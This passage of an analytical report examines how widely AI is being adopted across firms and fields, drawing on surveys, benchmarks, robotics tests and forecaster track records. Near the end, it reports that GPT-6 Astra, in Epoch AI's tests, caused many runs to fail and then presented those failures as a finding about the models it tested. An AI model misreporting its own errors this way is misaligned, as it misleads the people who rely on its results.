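This assumes that the carry-over is real and equal between all tasks, and it ignores the 100 percent ceiling. Even so, the same improvement in AI could have a small effect or one three times as large.

This kind of carry-over mostly increases depth. It is weak evidence that the application frontier will widen, because all the tasks in the second test come from lists of what occupations already do. The home result is the closest to real widening, because it concerns people taking a tool from their job into a different part of life. Workers who change occupation could also take a tool with them, but the survey doesn't follow people over time.

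Average weekly time spent on AI among people who use it at work has been flat since November 2024. This fits the learning account less well, because the average should tend to rise if experience steadily led people to more uses. But new users probably start with light use, which would hide growth among more experienced users.

### What firms report

Surveys of firms give very different figures for AI adoption, mostly because they count different things. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three American surveys from late 2025.

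| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms using AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Employees whose firm uses generative AI | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Employees whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Suppose nine firms have 5 employees each and a tenth has 955. If only the large firm uses AI, 10 percent of firms use it, but 95.5 percent of employees work for a firm that does.

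The percentage of firms that use AI does not measure how much each firm uses it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms use AI, but the executives' own use averages only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

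#### How many functions use AI

The Census Bureau's second AI supplement, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026, asked firms about their AI use in 15 business functions (Grundy and Breaux 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57 percent of the firms using AI in any function used it in only one to three. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52 percent of users), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common. Since 18 percent of firms used AI, only about 8 percent of all firms used it in four or more functions.

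AI can have wide scope in the economy even if each firm uses it for only a few functions, a pattern that looks like clustering. If bakeries used AI only for marketing and law firms used it only for documents, each firm's use would be narrow, but the technology would serve both trades. Many American firms are also too small to have 15 separate functions. Around 117,000 businesses answered the survey, but the response rate was about 10 percent, and the person answering for a firm may not know what its staff do with chatbots.

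OpenAI's study of ChatGPT Enterprise emphasised how many kinds of tasks workers bring to AI. It conflicts with the Census figures less than it seems to, because it covered organisations that had bought an AI product for their staff, while the Census figures include firms that have barely started using AI.

Comparing kinds of AI is more useful to a forecaster than a single count for AI as a whole. *Who Adopts AI?* found that firms use machine learning and language processing in several functions but confine other advanced technologies to particular operations. That could be an early sign that machine learning and language processing will have wider scope, or it could reflect that their software has been easy to buy for longer.

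#### Is the number rising?

Nobody can yet say whether firms are using AI in more functions than before. The first Census supplement, which ran from December 2023 to February 2024, asked firms which of 17 types of AI application they used in producing goods or services. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common types were marketing automation, used by 28 percent of AI users, and virtual agents, used by 22 percent. These categories overlap and don't correspond to the later round's list of functions, so the two rounds can't be compared on this point.

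In a McKinsey survey from April 2023, 55 percent of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one function, and 33 percent said it used AI in more than one. That implies that three in five of the organisations using AI already used it in multiple functions, but the survey was worldwide and left out many of the small businesses that make up most American firms.

The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The Census Bureau then changed its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent, a larger increase than in the previous two years. On the new question, the share rose further, from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use,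 every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the October release that the share had reached 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees.

If the number of firms using AI grows rapidly, the average number of functions they use it for could stay low even if every firm were adding more, because new adopters usually start with one or two. To separate growth in adoption from growth in use within firms, the Census Bureau would have to repeat the 15-function question and separately report the answers of firms that had already adopted AI in the first round.

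#### What firms expect

Firms' forecasts of their own AI use have become more accurate. In September 2023, 6.3 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and 5.4 percent were using it by the end of February 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did so in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper.

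These are good forecasts of how many firms will use AI soon, but firms are less able to forecast its eventual scope. In the first supplement, 81 percent of firms with no plans to use AI said that it did not apply to their business. Some were probably right, but a firm that has never thought of a use for AI would give the same answer as one that has no use for it. Early radio companies, for example, saw no regular use for public broadcasting.

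## What capability tests show about where AI succeeds

A capability test gives an AI system a set task and has a person or a program mark the result, so it produces evidence even about fields where nobody uses AI. When a field has no AI use, usage data can't show whether AI fails at the work or people haven't adopted it yet.

Bank tellers use AI much less than their exposure scores predicted. If AI does badly when tested on tellers' tasks, their use will probably stay low until AI improves. If it does well, the obstacle is cost, rules or habit, and use could grow without a better model. Forecasters can run such tests before anyone adopts the technology, but only on tasks they have thought of.

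### The checkable-answer explanation

Programming accounts for a large share of AI use, and code is easy to check. Some researchers think the two facts are connected through *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by scoring its repeated attempts at a task and making high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can quickly run code against tests or check a proof written in a formal language, but no comparable check exists for a legal strategy or a wedding speech.

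The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The ideal task for training has an agreed right answer and a check that takes seconds, can be run on many answers at once, closely reflects their quality and can rank them. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem of this kind within a few years, leaving a "jagged edge" between these tasks and the rest.

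Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task in the 1980s was whether someone could write it down as a fixed procedure, as with bookkeeping. For AI, he thinks the best predictor is whether the system can practise the task, which requires that it can start over, make many attempts and be scored automatically. A forecaster could apply this by listing each field's tasks and marking those that can be checked automatically.

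The need to check AI's work may also limit its use after training. MIT Sloan describes an economic model, "Some Simple Economics of AGI", in which AI produces work faster than people can verify it. If that is right, AI could pass tests in a field and still be little used there.

### Do skills carry over?

The main reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Karpathy accepts that this can happen but treats it as a matter of luck. If carry-over is strong, early success in programming and mathematics is a stage on the way to wide scope, and the clustering of uses there doesn't show that AI's scope will stay narrow.

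Whether a task is checkable also depends on how good AI already is. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* follows attempts at one task, reproducing an experiment, which has 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed outright until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the attempts were so poor that a checker would have had little basis for ranking them, and a forecaster would have listed the task as uncheckable. Once models produced partial solutions, a checker could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones.

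*9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* argues against treating hard-to-verify tasks as one category. A bridge design that takes an expensive expert a week to check is hard to verify for a different reason than a poem whose quality experts disagree about. One commenter on the post expects AI to automate the tasks that are expensive to check much sooner than the other kinds.

The choice of tests also makes the clustering look stronger than it is. Wei notes that almost all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade are easy to mark, so benchmark results would show success mostly in checkable fields even if AI were improving equally everywhere. The most informative tests are those that can be marked only by using human judgement, laboratory experiments or later events.

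### Results by field

| Test | What decides the score | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics problems | A program | 98% |
| GDPval, professional work in 44 occupations | Experts comparing AI's work with a professional's | About 74% wins or ties |
| Epoch AI's own office tasks | The standards it applies to employees | 65% of requirements met |
| Remote Labor Index, freelance projects | Human evaluators | 15.8% as good as a professional's |
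| GPT-6.2's small binding proteins | A laboratory | 10.9% bind |
| Hardest real-robot tasks on RoboDojo-RC | Whether the robot finishes | About 10% |

These percentages measure different things, so the order of the rows is only a rough guide. Mathematics is at the top, as Wei and Karpathy would expect.

#### Mathematics

The 98 percent comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. According to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that carry a million-dollar prize, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. These problems had no answer key, so solving them is evidence of carry-over, though within a single field.

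Ease of checking helps explain where AI succeeds, but what each company chooses to train for probably matters too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software, 164 to 167, even though both fields are easy to check.

#### Paid professional work

OpenAI built GDPval from tasks written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in nine sectors of the American economy. Experts compare each AI result with a professional's version. The 74 percent predates the newest models, and OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. (The article also reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on a set of abstract puzzles with one kind of software around it and 99.9 percent with another, which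 shows how much a test's set-up can matter.)

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* is more current but rates models against one another, not against people. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, and the third-placed model has 1856. On the usual Elo formula, the leader would win about 51 percent of contests between the two.

AI scores much lower on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields that took professionals over 6,000 hours (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects, or 6. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, for Claude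 Fable 5. Part of the rise comes from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticises the work. Companies have released stronger models since.

The gap between the two tests arises partly because the freelance projects include a lot of 3D design, video and audio, where the AI has to operate graphical programs and judge the result by eye or ear. Both tests may overstate what AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job.

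The freelance results are some evidence against the checkable-answer explanation. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge tuned to match their verdicts on older models, but the judge was far too lenient on newer ones. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 percent. The work therefore had no reliable automatic score, yet AI's success rate rose sixfold. This suggests that skills carried over from other tasks, unless AI companies trained on checkable parts of the same work.

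How long a freelance task takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which holds for software. On the freelance projects, AI's success did not fall as human working time rose. Models still could not transcribe music, but they finished in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours.

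The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met 65 percent of the requirements and did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that need judgment. Hong (2026) tested six newer models the next month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees. The uneven performance across types of task fits the checkable-answer explanation better than the freelance results do.

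Some testers choose fields based on an assumption about AI's eventual scope. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12 percent. They left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. Their test can't show whether AI is succeeding in the sectors they left out.

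Success on tests seems to be followed by more use. Newsroom America summarises OpenAI research that linked benchmark gains to faster growth in business use, with technical departments leading. This is evidence more about how heavily AI is used than about how widely, and it comes from a company that sells the product.

### General and specialised models

AI could reach many fields through one general model or through many specialised ones. This affects the feedback between the core technology and its users, because a better general model can help both weather forecasters and law firms, while a better hurricane model does little for a law firm. Counting both kinds of use together could make AI look broad for the same reason nanotechnology did.

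Specialised models used to do protein design, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general models that design proteins using reasoning and code. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets. The laboratory tested 322 of them, and 35 (about 11 percent) bound, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported a 19 percent success rate, though a fair comparison would need the same targets and the same definition of success. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to write the amino-acid sequences for its designs and to choose which ones to test.

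In a second experiment, OpenAI's models rewrote the binding parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of 182 versions bound. On a computer-scored benchmark, an unreleased OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7 to 27.8 percent, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. General models have therefore come close to a specialized one in a field where checking an answer takes a laboratory. As recently as December 2025, Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* reported that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics because biology requires lab work.

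Hurricane prediction remains a task for specialized models. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from decades of weather records, and its forecasts can be checked against each storm within days. Its success is evidence that machine learning suits weather forecasting, but not that a chatbot would be good at it.

Forecasting world events lies between the two, since the AI entrants are often general models inside purpose-built software. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions on subjects such as elections. In an earlier 2026 round, people took the top two places and an AI came third. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems held the top two places by September.

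Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that other claims of parity compare new AI systems with forecasts that people made largely on their own in July 2024. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Cup, where people and machines compete in the same season.

### Physical work

People rarely use chatbots for manual work, and tests suggest that AI's limited ability is a large part of the reason. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best general model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark that uses real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it gains from interest in the subject.

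Progress has been fast, however. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. General language models now rank first and second, ahead of models built only for robots.

These models control robots by writing code, and across 21 of them, those with higher coding scores usually ranked higher at robot control (rank correlation 0.81). This is some of the best evidence that skill in a field where results are easy to check carries over to a distant one. But GPT-6.2 Astra did far better at robot control than its coding scores predict, and Playground thinks AI companies have begun training models directly for robotics. Robot control may itself be partly checkable, since a simulator can reset and score a robot's attempts.

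Playground's forecasts show that a short record is a weak basis for prediction. A year from now, the best system would finish about 90% of the hardest tasks if progress continued at the pace since September, but about 25% at the pace of the past two years.

### The jagged frontier since 2023

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues published in 2023. They gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and let some of them use GPT-4. On 18 product-development tasks, those with GPT-4 finished 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced clearly better work.

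The team also designed a task to be just beyond what GPT-4 could do. Consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company, and the notes contained details that changed what the figures meant. About 84 percent of consultants without AI got the answer right, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to. The result shows that GPT-4's abilities were uneven, but one task chosen to make AI fail can't show how much work was beyond them.

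Today's agents can read a spreadsheet and notes together, so they can probably do that task now. They still make similar mistakes on harder work. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, which caused 22 percent of the runs to return no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

AI now clearly succeeds at some other tasks. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. AI can do more than before, but its abilities are still uneven. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning uneven artificial general intelligence.

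### Did forecasters misjudge AI's pace or its range?

In October 2026, Todd compared about 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
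| LiveCodeBench Pro programming score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
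| Large effects on GDP and jobs by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

Other evaluations rate forecasters more favorably. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly close on five benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent. For SWE-bench Verified, a software test, the forecast was too high, at 88 percent against an actual 80.9 percent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and the estimate was later revised to about 75 percent. Todd's finding therefore holds for many forecasters but not all.

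Nearly every question in the table is about pace, meaning how high one number will be by a certain date. A forecaster can get the pace wrong and still be right about range if AI reaches the expected fields in the expected order, but sooner.

Mathematics is the clearest case of misjudging the range of work AI could do. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly from expecting a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. That expectation made the forecast too narrow about which kinds of work AI could do.

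Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or jobs, but those effects depend on adoption as much as ability. Scoring how well they predicted AI's range would require forecasts that ranked fields by when AI would succeed in each, and none of the forecasts in the table did this.
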